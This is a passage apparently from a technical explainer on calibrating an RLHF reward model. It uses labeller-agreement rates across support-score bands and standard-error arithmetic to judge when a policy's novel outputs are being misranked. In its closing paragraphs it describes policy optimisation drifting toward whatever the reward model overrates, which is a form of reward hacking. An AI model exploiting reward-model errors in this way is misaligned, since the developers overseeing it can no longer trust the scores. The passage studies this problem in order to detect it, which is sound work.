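| Median to 90th percentile | 38% | 25% | 73% | 3.1 points |
| 90th to 99th percentile | 16% | 30% | 66% | 3.3 points |
| Above the 99th percentile | 6% | 30% | 55% | 3.5 points |

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n labels is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 3.5 points for 200 labels when p is near 50%. The 19-point gap between the first and last bands has a standard error of 4.7 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 7-point gap between the middle two bands has a standard error of 4.6 points and could easily be noise. Reducing that standard error to 2.5 points would take about 700 labels per band.

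With these labels, the developer can use the support score to estimate error. Weighting each band's accuracy by its share of responses gives an estimated accuracy of 71% at step 100 and 66% at step 400. The developer can repeat this calculation at later steps without more labels, as long as accuracy within each band stays about the same. A further 200 labels could compare the current policy with an earlier checkpoint. If people preferred the current policy only 44% of the time, with a standard error of 3.5 points, it would probably have passed its peak. This would bring the total to 1,000 labels, about 3% of the size of the original dataset.

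If accuracy were instead about 74% in every band, the policy's novelty would not be harming the reward model's ranking, and the developer could ignore the alarm. If accuracy were 58% in every band, including the well-supported ones, something other than poor support would be causing the errors. If the labellers themselves prefer the wrong responses, the reward model can agree with them in every band and still be wrong.

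Without such labels, a low support score shows only that the accuracy measured on the old data may not apply to these responses. That is a good reason to send them to labellers first, and it may also be a reason to pause training or lower their reward scores if mistakes would be serious. It isn't evidence that the responses are bad or that their reward scores are too high. A high support score doesn't show that the reward model is right either, because the model can be wrong even where data are plentiful.

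The calibration can also become outdated, especially if the developer starts to penalise low support. The policy will then move into the well-supported bands, and optimisation will favour whatever the reward model overrates there. An accuracy of 74% measured before the penalty might no longer hold, so the developer would have to buy new labels in those bands, even though the support score would look better.
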